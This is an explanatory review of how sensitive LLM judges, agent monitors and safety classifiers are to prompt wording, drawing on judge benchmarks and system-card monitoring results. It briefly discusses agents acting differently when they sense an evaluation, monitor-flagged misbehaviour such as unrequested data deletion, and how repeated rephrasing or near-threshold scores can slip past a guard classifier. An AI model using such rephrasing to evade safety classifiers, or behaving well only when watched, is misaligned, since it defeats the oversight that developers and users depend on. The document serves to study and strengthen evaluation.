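# How fragile are safety guarantees that hold only for one exact prompt wording?

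## What are judges, monitors and classifiers, and where does wording enter?

A large language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text one short piece (a token) at a time. Developers test these models for safety before release and monitor them afterwards. Both jobs involve far more text than people can read, so developers give most of the reading to other language models. For example, one model responds to ten thousand dangerous requests, a second model marks each response safe or unsafe, and developers publish the share marked unsafe as the safety figure.

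The second model also works from a prompt, which could almost certainly have been worded differently without changing its meaning. If one of those other wordings would have changed the marks, then the published figure describes the model plus one particular wording, and any guarantee based on the figure depends on that wording without stating it.

### The evaluators

A *judge* is a language model that reads a text or a record of behaviour together with instructions and returns a *verdict*, which is a label from a small fixed set or a score on a scale. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark for judges, uses four tasks: deciding whether a statement is true, rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, picking the more relevant of two passages, and picking the better of two responses. The judge is often a general-purpose model, and only the instructions determine whether it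 judges truth or coherence on a given call.

A *monitor* is a judge or detector that watches an AI agent and flags suspicious actions or reasoning. An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a command line. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes how OpenAI used a monitor. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, had the new model redo the final turn of each in simulation, and ran the monitor over the results. The monitor assigns a category of misbehaviour and a severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Some monitors read only the chain of thought, which is the working notes a model writes before it acts. Others read only the actions, and OpenAI's production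 monitor reads both.

A *safety classifier*, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. One example is Meta's Llama Guard 3, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 further trained specifically to classify text against 13 categories of hazard, from violent crimes to defamation.

Many classifiers compute a number and use a *threshold* to turn it into a label. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a guard for Bangla prompts that estimates the probability that a prompt is unsafe and refuses at 0.43 or above. Below that, it sends the prompt to review if its most likely label has a probability of 0.55 or less, and allows everything else. A second setting refuses at 0.35 or above, which catches more unsafe prompts but also refuses more harmless ones. Under the first setting, the guard would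 refuse a prompt that scores 0.44 but not a rewording that scores 0.42, even though a difference that small would hardly show in an average score.

### From verdicts to a safety claim

Take the claim "this model produces unsafe output in under 1% of cases". What somebody counted, in order to make it, was verdicts. An evaluator can get those wrong in two directions. Its *miss rate* is the share of truly unsafe items that it passes as safe, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of truly safe items that it flags. If a fraction *u* of the outputs is truly unsafe, the miss rate is *m* and the false alarm rate is *f*, then the share that the evaluator flags is

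$$u(1-m) + (1-u)f.$$

Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses, of which 200 (2%) are actually unsafe. A judge that misses 60% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flags 0.1% of the safe ones will flag about 90 in total, 80 unsafe and 10 safe. That is 0.9%, so the claim passes. If rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning lowers the miss rate to 40%, the total rises to about 130, or 1.3%, and the claim fails even though the model under test hasn't changed.

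When misbehaviour is very rare, false alarms can make up most of a monitor's flags. In OpenAI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra drew 34 flags at severity 3 or higher (0.063% of tasks), against 73 (0.135%) for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A false alarm rate of one in two thousand would produce about 27 flags over that many tasks even with no misbehaviour. The comparison between the two models is more reliable than either figure because the same monitor labelled both runs, but only if it errs equally on both models. Comparisons over time are even less reliable. OpenAI warns that safety scores from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones because policies, graders and datasets have changed.

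Evaluator errors can also affect public grades. MLCommons, an industry consortium, gives the top mark in its AILuminate safety benchmark to systems with fewer than 0.1% violating responses, as classified by a combination of fine-tuned safety evaluators. If an evaluator wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless responses, a system whose responses were all harmless would miss the top mark.

A *certificate* is a stated bound on a system's error or behaviour, together with the conditions under which the bound holds and the proof or statistics behind it. For example, one certificate might be "With 95% confidence, this judge misses at most 5% of unsafe responses, for responses drawn from the same source as the test set." These conditions include the source of the responses but not the wording of the judge's instruction, even though the testers used only one wording.

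In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) discuss a hypothetical system of agents that prepares risk assessments before surgery. A patient who once received the chemotherapy drug bleomycin may develop severe lung damage, even years later, from the high oxygen levels that are routine under general anaesthesia, and the relevant note can be hard to find in the record. If the system leaves it out and the judge still passes the assessment, the patient could be harmed. They argue that the safety case for such a system should rest on evidence from its evaluation points, where a judge or a person checks the output. They list instability under prompt changes among the reasons that evidence is hard to reproduce, and they propose calling in a human when several evaluators disagree.

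### Instruction wording and content wording

An evaluator usually receives two pieces of text, an instruction and an item to evaluate. *Instruction wording* is the phrasing of the question, rubric or policy, and *content wording* is the phrasing of the item. Researchers can study the effect of either one by rewriting that text and keeping the other fixed. To study content wording, for example, they can rewrite a blunt dangerous request as a polite one that is equally dangerous, and ask the evaluator the same question about both.

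The developer writes the instruction and can keep its wording fixed. Nobody can do the same for the content being evaluated, because users write the prompts and the monitored agent writes its own chain of thought.

Some safety classifiers have little or no instruction to reword, but they still have to handle any phrasing their users come up with. One example is the streaming version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. *SalamahBench* (2026) explains that it labels text token by token through built-in classification heads, which are small output layers that give a label directly. The generative version does use a written instruction. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) prints its fixed template, which tells the model to check the last message against a list of unsafe categories and answer safe, controversial or unsafe.

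Other classifiers do take instructions in the prompt. *Llama Guard* (2023) describes an early model of this kind, whose prompt includes a list of hazards with descriptions, so a developer can swap in a different list. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* recommends its models for classifying content against a written policy the user provides. Two companies that ban the same things will word their policies differently, so each will run a classifier that nobody else has tested with that exact wording.

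Monitors can also be given detailed instructions. In one test, OpenAI placed a decoy server, off limits to the agent, next to a very hard hacking task. A second model judged from the agent's chain of thought whether the agent had behaved well only because it had seen through the set-up. OpenAI's written briefing for this monitor included the rule that general awareness of being in an evaluation does not count as awareness of the decoy. That rule determines which cases the monitor flags, and it could have been worded in many ways.

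### One statement, two instructions

A *paraphrase* is a rewording that is meant to leave the meaning, and so the correct verdict, unchanged. Bellibatlu and colleagues use this pair for judging facts:

- "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only."
- "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

For example, a program might paste the statement "Mount Everest is the tallest mountain on Earth" after the first instruction and send both to the judge. The judge computes a probability for each possible answer, say 0.55 for YES and 0.45 for NO, and returns YES. When the program pastes exactly the same statement after the second instruction, the probability of YES might be 0.46, so the judge returns NO. This change of verdict is a *flip*, and the *flip rate* is the share of items whose verdict changes between two conditions, here the two wordings.

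Spotting a flip doesn't require an answer key. If both instructions ask the same question and it has one right answer, one of the two verdicts is wrong, though the flip doesn't show which. But a judge that makes the same mistake under both wordings never flips, so a low flip rate is not evidence of accuracy.

Much depends on whether the two wordings ask the same question. A strict reader could point out that Everest is the highest mountain above sea level while Mauna Kea in Hawaii is taller from base to summit, and could add that "accurate" is a stricter standard than "factually correct". On that reading, the judge has answered two different questions and made no mistake. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not claim to have ruled this out. They check that both instructions in a pair request the same labels in the same direction, print all twenty of their templates, and say that treating "factually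 correct" and "accurate" as synonyms for a given judge is an assumption. The assumption seems safe here, since most people would take the two for the same question, but it gets less safe as instructions grow from one line to a page of policy.

Sometimes the judge returns no verdict. The provider may report that the model declined to answer, or the model may write something that the program cannot read as YES or NO. Bellibatlu and colleagues count unreadable answers as disagreement, but exclude refusals from the comparison and report them separately. Combining the two would hide that a paraphrase can also change whether the judge answers at all.

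### Why an identical prompt can get two answers

Even a genuine flip does not prove that the wording caused it, because the judge might have given different verdicts if someone had sent it the first prompt twice. A language model computes probabilities for the next token, and a separate step picks the token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this step as a weighted random choice, controlled by a setting called *temperature*. At temperature 1, the weights are the model's probabilities. Lower temperatures shift weight towards more likely tokens, and at 0 the step should always pick the most likely token.

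A judge answers in one token at temperature 1 and says YES with probability *p*. Two runs on the same prompt give different answers with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This flip rate on identical prompts is the judge's *repeat noise*. It is 49.5% at *p* = 0.55 and about 4% at *p* = 0.98.

Setting the temperature to 0 should make a model give the same output each time it gets the same prompt, but often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause to arithmetic. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of addition. The same prompt may therefore get slightly different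 probabilities depending on how busy the server is.

Small numerical differences between runs will not change a verdict to which the judge assigns a probability of 0.98, but they might flip one at 0.501. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which compares several graphics processors and batch sizes, reports negligible variation for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. This makes the effect of wording hard to isolate, because the borderline items that flip on their own are probably also the ones that a paraphrase flips most easily. To account for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues sent every item four times, twice under each instruction. They ran their judges at temperature 0, except Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which does not accept a temperature setting.

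### Ordinary rewording and deliberate attack

A rewording is ordinary, or innocent, when nobody chose the words for their effect on the verdict. For example, two engineers might write up the same rubric separately, a user might ask for something in her own way, or a vendor might tidy up a template between versions. In an adversarial rewording, somebody looks for the phrasing that produces the verdict they want. The best-known examples are jailbreaks, which OpenAI defines as adversarial prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training and elicit harmful help.

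The same sentence could appear in either setting, but it would have been selected differently. Suppose a classifier misses 2% of the phrasings of a dangerous request. A person who asks once, in whatever words come to mind, has a 2% chance of getting past it. A person who tries 50 phrasings has about a 64% chance of getting past it at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), if the chances are independent. OpenAI scores its multi-turn jailbreak tests on the same principle. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n*.

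Resistance to attack is therefore a harder standard to meet than robustness to ordinary rewording, which is the one to check first. A guarantee that breaks when a colleague writes "accurate" instead of "factually correct" fails even without an adversary, and running the test again with a second phrasing is enough to find this out.

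## How much of the reported sensitivity to wording is real?

Researchers have been rerunning tests with a second phrasing since at least 2023. Most of this work concerns models answering benchmark questions, where an answer key makes mistakes easy to count. Much of it reported that trivial rewording changes scores a lot, but part of that effect came from how the researchers marked the answers. An effect as large as the one reported would make any verdict from a language model suspect.

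### The early reports

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the words the same and varied the colons, spaces, line breaks, capitalization and list numbering. They measured the *spread*, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats. For LLaMA-2-13B, an open model of the time, the spread reached 76 points. The median spread was 7.5 points across ten formats per task.

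Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, collected about 5,000 paraphrases of task instructions, ran 20 models on 39 tasks, and found that the ranking of the models depended on the paraphrase. On one task, T0pp ranked first under one instruction and ninth under another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's score by 46.

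Nobody would pick these models as judges today, since most had between 80 million and 15 billion parameters and the strongest was GPT-3.5-Turbo. The marking was also crude. Mizrahi and colleagues scored many of their tasks by exact string matching, which they call "somewhat strict". Sclar and colleagues used two rules. Under *probability ranking*, the program checks whether the model gives the right option a higher probability than the other options, regardless of what the model would write. Under *exact prefix matching*, the model writes an answer, which has to begin with the expected string. The median spread was 7.5 points under the first rule and between 12 and 28 under the second, depending on the model. Under prefix matching, accuracy also rose and fell with how often the model named any valid option, with a correlation above 0.93 for the Falcon models. Many of the answers marked wrong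 were therefore replies that the program couldn't match to any valid option.

An example from Mizrahi and colleagues supports the same conclusion. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 4% when asked which of two words was longer, but 70% when the two words were in quotation marks. Guessing would score about 50%, so not knowing the answers can't explain the 4%. The model probably answered in a form that the marking script rejected.

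### The case against the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each, and marked the answers in two ways. First they used each benchmark's usual rule, which was probability ranking for multiple choice and some form of text matching for open questions. Such rules can take marks off a correct answer because of how it is written. On a benchmark about stories, "Fifty years" gets half marks when the key has "50 years". Then they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and asked it whether the two answers matched.

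The difference was largest on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Under the rule, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Hua and colleagues give the range with the judge as 0.17, but twelve scores with that deviation cannot spread so widely, so they probably meant 0.017. The judge also cut the deviation of the older Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.14 to 0.02, so newer models cannot be the whole explanation. On the MATH benchmark, where the usual rule already matches equivalent expressions, the ranking of the models was equally stable under both methods, so the remedy does not have to be a judge.

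The results are weaker on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. For the four open models, the average correlation between model rankings under different templates rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. For all seven models it is 0.90, probably because the three commercial models stay ahead of the others whatever the template.

Hua and colleagues also had three students mark answers by hand, covering 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 86% of the questions on ARC-Challenge, 52% on GPQA and 73% across all six benchmarks. So on 24 of the 50 GPQA questions, Gemma-2 was right under some templates and wrong under others. Rigid scoring can't be the reason, because people marked the answers.

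The flip rate between two templates is lower than 48%, because one odd template out of twelve is enough to spoil perfect agreement. Figures from Hua and colleagues put the average flip rate on GPQA at roughly 8% to 16%. A question with one odd template disagrees on 11 of the 66 possible pairs, which gives an average of at least 8%. Their agreement statistic, Fleiss' kappa, was 0.67, which means that disagreement was a third of what chance would produce. Chance disagreement on a right-or-wrong outcome is at most 50%, so the flip rate was at most about 16%. Hua and colleagues describe this as minimal variation, which is fair for a benchmark score, but it is a lot for a guarantee about individual verdicts.

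### How accuracy can stand still while answers flip

An average hides flips that cancel out. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, use a measure that keeps them visible, adapting a decomposition from Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Let *Y* be 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't, and let *q* be the share of prompt versions under which it gets a given question right. With the variance and the mean on the right taken over the questions,

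$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(q)}_{\text{item term}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}[\,q(1-q)\,]}_{\text{prompt term}}.$$

The first term is large when some questions are reliably easy and others reliably hard. The second is large when the same question goes from right to wrong as the prompt changes. Here is an invented case with four questions and four wordings:

| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Mean | Variance across wordings |
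|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Accuracy* | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | | |

The item term is the variance of the four means, 0.125. The prompt term is the average of the last column, also 0.125. Wording therefore accounts for half of the total variance of 0.25. The standard deviation that Hua and colleagues use would still be zero, because accuracy is exactly 50% under every wording. Doubling the prompt term gives the flip rate, which is the chance that the model gets a question right under one wording and wrong under another when the two are drawn independently at random. Here it is 25%.

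The two papers conflict much less than they appear to, because prompt changes can account for a large share of the variance while a model's average score stays steady. Romanou and colleagues report that changes to the prompt account for up to half of the variance, with roughly half for most of the open models they tested and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that average accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and attributes 2.7% of the variance of that average to the prompt.

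Rankings moved more. Romanou and colleagues found that a single change to the prompts altered the order of their six open models in 63% of cases. However, even a swap between two adjacent models counts as a change, and for paraphrased prompts without worked examples, the old and new rankings still correlated at 0.84 or above.

### Why "half" is an upper bound

Romanou and colleagues ran each version of each question once. Let *r* be the model's chance of getting a given question right under a given version, over many runs, and let *q* now be the average of *r* over the versions. The full decomposition has three terms:

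$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(q)}_{\text{item}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}[\,\operatorname{Var}_{\text{versions}}(r)\,]}_{\text{prompt}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}[\,r(1-r)\,]}_{\text{run}}.$$

The last term is repeat noise, which can't be estimated from one run per wording. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time however it is worded. Scoring one run per wording as 1 or 0 gives a variance of about 0.21, and the two-term formula includes all of it in prompt sensitivity, even though the true sensitivity is zero. Repeat noise can only add to the measured prompt term, so that term is an upper bound. Romanou and colleagues say so, and assume that the noise is small because decoding was close to deterministic. This assumption is plausible for most questions but least plausible for borderline ones, where answers can flip between runs even at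 temperature 0.

Rerunning the original prompt can change the conclusion about how sensitive a model is to wording. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for models that review scientific papers, includes such a rerun. The minor flaws that the systems extracted under paraphrased prompts overlapped with the original ones by 0.75, while those from two runs of the *same* prompt overlapped by 0.68. Without the rerun, the differences under paraphrased prompts would have looked like an effect of the paraphrasing.

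Harsher changes to the prompt also raise the prompt share automatically, as Romanou and colleagues point out, and some of theirs are very harsh. Their default typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, and another change puts five quotation marks at each end of the prompt.

Rigid scoring is also still in use. The scoring program reads the model's choice only from inside a specified answer tag. With the added quotation marks and a few worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 10.7% across six multiple-choice benchmarks, well below what guessing would normally get. Many of its answers were probably outside the tag, which is the problem Hua and colleagues described.

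### Typos and paraphrases

The breakdown by type of change is the more useful result in *Brittlebench* for safety judges. The table gives average accuracy without worked examples on the six multiple-choice benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues tried three styles of paraphrase, and the last column shows each model's accuracy with the style that lowered it most.

| Model | Original accuracy | Points lost to typos | Points lost to the worst paraphrase style |
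|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.28 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.32 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.54 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.49 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.32 | none (gained 1.78) |

Paraphrases lower average accuracy by less than a point for most of these models. GPT-5 is the exception, though the size of its drop is uncertain. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the benchmarks, the 95% interval ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points. They also ran GPT-5 at its minimum reasoning setting, so it might do better at a higher one. As in the invented table, these drops in average accuracy could hide a larger number of flips.

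Romanou and colleagues warn that because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, the rewriting may have made questions easier by smoothing out their language, or models may do better on text that a model wrote. The gain for Llama-3.1-8B fits either explanation. Two engineers who write up the same rubric separately won't produce rewrites of that kind, and their versions might differ more. Mizrahi and colleagues tested paraphrases written by people and found rankings just as unstable, but they used old models and exact string matching. Testing recent models on human paraphrases with lenient marking would show how much of the sensitivity is real, but none of these four studies does so.

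The evidence so far suggests that rigid scoring and weak models produced most of the very large swings reported in 2023 and 2024. A smaller but real sensitivity remains. On hard questions, a model's individual answers still change with the wording, even when people grade them.

### What this means for judges

Hua and colleagues recommend wider use of judges, which is good advice for benchmarks with an answer key. But their judge had an easy task, because it was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the reply matched. A safety judge usually has no correct answer and has to apply a policy to a response that may be borderline. Hua and colleagues checked their judge by replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini, which barely changed the results on ARC-Challenge, but they never reworded the judge's instructions.

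Sensitivity to wording that would be a measurement artefact on a benchmark is real for some safety classifiers. *POSIX* (2024), which proposes an index of prompt sensitivity, notes that the probability a model gives to a response can vary significantly between versions of a prompt even when the response stays the same. This is a reason not to score benchmarks by probabilities, but a classifier with a refusal threshold acts on the probability, so the variation can change whether it refuses.

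*Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of errors in models' reasoning, distinguishes the tested model's sensitivity to wording, which appears as a change in error rate when its prompt is reworded, from the judge's sensitivity, which appears as a change in labels when the judge's prompt is reworded. Replacing a matching rule with a judge makes the score depend less on how the model phrases its answer, but also makes it depend on how the judge's instructions are phrased. The judge's stability therefore needs to be measured separately, and there is reason to doubt it. In a small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two equivalent instructions on only eight questions out of ten.

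## Do judges return the same verdict when their instructions are reworded?

Judges return the same verdict on most items when their instructions are reworded, but the exceptions are common enough to matter. Counting the verdicts that changed because of rewording takes care, because judges also change their verdicts when the instructions stay the same.

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, shows that a raw count of changed verdicts can overstate the effect of rewording. Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature 0. Describing the task as coding assistance in the instructions changed the outcome (win, loss or tie) on 23.3% of the prompts. But simply rerunning the original instructions changed 21.2% of outcomes, and rerunning the version with the description changed 17.7%. The two reruns average about 19.5%, so the description accounts for only 3.8 points.

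### Subtracting repeat noise

The *excess flip rate* is the flip rate under rewording minus the repeat noise. It must be calculated separately for each judge because repeat noise varies so much between them. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 and found flip rates from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most flips were on close calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. GPT-4.1's 21.2% is higher still, partly because Yorke chose two evenly matched models, which produced many close calls.

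JudgeSense, the benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues, builds the subtraction into its main measure. It records how often a judge agrees with itself across two wordings, and how often it agrees with itself when the identical prompt is sent again:

$$\Delta\mathrm{JSS} = \mathrm{JSS}_{\text{para}} - \mathrm{JSS}_{\text{rep}}.$$

JSS stands for Judge Sensitivity Score. A flip is a disagreement, so the excess flip rate is this number with the sign reversed.

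Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5 under two wordings of the instructions. It gave the same rating under both wordings for 198 summaries (79.2%). When it received each prompt a second time, it repeated its rating in 499 of 500 cases (99.8%). Its excess flip rate, the difference between these two percentages, is therefore 20.6 points (95% interval 15.4 to 25.8). Random variation between runs explains almost none of Haiku's flips, although it explains most of GPT-4.1's.

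### How a noisy judge can look stable

Subtracting repeat noise from the flip rate gives an excess that depends on how the judge's answers are sampled, as well as on the rewording. The earlier judge of the Everest statement gave YES a probability of 0.55 under one wording and 0.46 under the other. If the judge always returns its most likely answer, the verdict flips every time and repeat noise is zero, so the excess flip rate on this item is 100%. If it samples at temperature 1, two runs disagree 50.4% of the time under different wordings and 49.6% of the time, on average, under the same wording. The excess is then only 0.8 points, although the rewording changed the probabilities by the same amount in both cases.

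In general, if the judge returns verdict *k* with probability $p_k$ under one wording and $q_k$ under the other, the expected excess flip rate on an item is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

Random sampling keeps these probabilities away from 0 and 1, which makes the differences smaller, and squaring shrinks them again.

One of the DeepSeek judges changed its coherence rating on 37% of summaries whether or not the wording of its instructions changed. Its agreement was 0.628 across wordings and 0.630 on reruns. Based only on the difference of −0.002, it would rank as the most stable coherence judge in the benchmark, because the difference doesn't show how often ratings change on reruns.

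For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret a result when the judge agrees with itself on fewer than 90% of reruns. This rule excludes 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task. It raises the average loss on coherence from 0.158 to 0.181, which favours their headline result, but all their pooled conclusions hold without it.

The same problem appeared when Haiku ran inside an agent harness, the software that lets a model work as an agent. The harness sent items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. Haiku's flip rate on coherence more than doubled, from 20.8% to 44%, but its excess flip rate fell from 20.6 points to 12.4 because its self-agreement fell to 0.684. A developer who wants to know how far to trust a single verdict needs the raw flip rate. The excess rate measures only how much of the flipping comes from the wording, so a low value is little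 reassurance if the judge is noisy.

### Twenty-five judges on four tasks

JudgeSense contains 880 items, all from human-labelled datasets. Each item comes with two of the five short instructions for its task. The judges ran with their reasoning switched off where the provider allowed it. The table gives excess flip rates in percentage points for the judges that pass the 90% rule.

| Task | Possible answers | Items | Judges counted | Average excess | Lowest and highest judge |
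|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 250 | 19 | 18.1 | 6.2 and 33.2 |
| Factuality | yes or no | 250 | 24 | 5.7 | 1.2 and 14.0 |
| Preference | A or B | 130 | 20 | 4.5 | 0.0 and 13.1 |
| Relevance | A or B | 250 | 24 | 3.4 | −0.8 and 11.4 |

The 25 judges behind these averages come from eight developers, and seven of the judges are Alibaba's. Models from one developer share training data and methods, so they probably share quirks too, and treating them as independent would overstate the evidence. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore group the judges by developer when they estimate uncertainty.

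All four averages still differ from zero after this grouping, but this is a weak result because the expected excess is a sum of squares, which is above zero for any judge whose probabilities move at all. The more useful test is whether the average exceeds 2 points, which Bellibatlu and colleagues chose as the smallest effect that matters in practice after seeing the first judge's results. Coherence and factuality pass, preference narrowly fails, and relevance falls well short. Only coherence would pass with a threshold of 5 points.

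The choice of judge matters about as much as the task. On coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2 points, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 18.0 and Llama 3.1 8B lost 33.2. This larger set of judges doesn't support the conclusion of an earlier version of the benchmark, since withdrawn, which tested three Anthropic models and found that the task matters more than the judge. Model size is also a poor predictor of the loss. Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters lost 6.0, 4.2 and 4.4 points on factuality.

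Rigid marking explained many of the early reports about benchmarks, and it could also explain some of the smaller losses here, because unreadable replies count as disagreements. On relevance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable replies in 33% of its calls on one side of the comparison and 12% on the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues say that the model's 15.8-point loss there is not evidence about wording. The largest loss in the benchmark was on coherence, where unreadable replies never exceeded 0.8% for any judge, so that loss is a real change in ratings.

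### OpenAI's models as judges

JudgeSense didn't test an OpenAI judge. Yorke's experiment with GPT-4.1 partly fills this gap, but most of its changes were bigger than a paraphrase. Telling the judge to put accuracy ahead of helpfulness gave an excess of 6.7 points, while the average score moved by half a point out of 100. Those flips need not be mistakes, since the new instruction changed the judging criteria. Asking for the verdict without reasoning first gave an excess of 28.2 points, mostly because the judge declared many more ties. That change also removed several other instructions.

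The coding-assistance description is the closest thing to a paraphrase in this experiment, because on coding prompts it only repeated what was already clear from the prompt. On those prompts the excess was 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero. Most of the description's effect came from mathematics prompts, where the description was wrong.

The 28.2-point excess also depends on which rerun rate is subtracted. GPT-4.1 changed 21.2% of outcomes on reruns when it reasoned first but only 5.6% when it gave the verdict alone. Yorke subtracts the average of the two. The excess would be 20.5 points using only the reasoning-first rate and 36.0 using only the verdict-alone rate. When two versions of a prompt differ this much in noise, part of the excess reflects one version being more consistent than the other.

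*The Coin Flip Judge?* handles noise by taking the majority verdict over repeated runs instead of subtracting the noise. It used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini at temperature 1 and shuffled the order of the two answers. Over 50 runs per question, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority, including any differences caused by a preference for the answer shown first. To test wording, each judge evaluated ten questions 20 times under each of two prompts. The majority verdict changed on three questions for GPT-4.1-mini and on the two already mentioned for GPT-4o-mini. Ten questions are too few for a reliable rate. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, and the answers were so close in quality that even a majority verdict over 20 runs could change by chance.

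### Five wordings and a human yardstick

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) is the largest experiment and reports the largest losses. It tested five judge models on 33 pairs of datasets and evaluation tasks, with five wordings of each instruction, for 825 conditions. The five wordings were the original and four alternatives written by Claude 3 Opus. One wording is "Is the response understandable?", while another uses the phrase "clear and easy to comprehend".

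They measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa, the chance-corrected statistic that Hua and colleagues also used, where 1 means perfect agreement. Five runs of the same prompt gave 0.89. Agreement across the five wordings was lower, but the reported figure is 0.24 in their text and an average of 0.40 in their results table.

The 0.40 comes from comparing each model only with itself across the wordings, then averaging over models and tasks. The 0.24 is about midway between two other figures in the text, 0.214 for yes/no tasks and 0.28 for the rest. No yes/no task in the table averages below 0.26, so reweighting the same rows couldn't produce 0.214. The lower figures probably come from pooling verdicts across models as well as wordings, which adds disagreement unrelated to wording. The 0.40 is therefore the better measure of the effect of rewording, and the loss is about 0.5.

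Random sampling causes a comparable loss. When Subasic and colleagues reran identical prompts at temperature 0.7 instead of near 0, agreement fell to 0.39.

People also agree less when their guidelines are reworded, so perfect agreement is too strict a standard. Subasic and colleagues cite two older annotation studies in which rewording lowered agreement by 0.09 and about 0.11. In their own study, ten annotators rated 650 items using the reworded instructions, with at least three annotators per item, and reached a kappa of 0.80. Other statistics from the same data are as low as 0.63. The annotators still did much better than the models, even though the comparison is a little unfair to them because they had to agree with one another, while each model only had to agree with itself.

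Some of the models' disagreement is legitimate, because not all of the rewordings are paraphrases. One set asks for a rating of overall quality from 1 to 10. The original tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. A second version lists coherence, informativeness and how well the response meets the user's needs, and a third lists accuracy and completeness. A careful person could give the same response a different rating under each. Agreement on this task was 0.28, compared with 0.69 on a task whose five wordings all ask whether the evidence supports an answer.

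Looser prompts probably don't explain the gap with people, though. The instructions labelled for the human study are fairly close paraphrases that ask how much of a reference answer's information a response conveys. The models averaged 0.39 on the matching task in the table.

Rewording also changed which model ranked first. Subasic and colleagues had one judge rank four models under five wordings. When the judge scored the correctness of answers to reading questions, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third and a Qwen model anywhere from first to last. The average rank correlation between wordings was 0.18. On one dialogue dataset, the ranking never changed, even with the same loose quality ratings that had produced a kappa of 0.28. A stable ranking is therefore no evidence of stable verdicts, since the models may be far enough apart that changed verdicts don't alter their order.

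### Do newer judges do better?

Newer judges are more consistent on clear-cut questions than these results suggest. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, asked ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, whether each of 600 answers to very hard exam questions was correct. They tested 60 designs, which varied the model, the amount of detail in the instructions and the reasoning effort. All 60 gave the same verdict on 429 of the 600 answers, and average accuracy was 96.5%.

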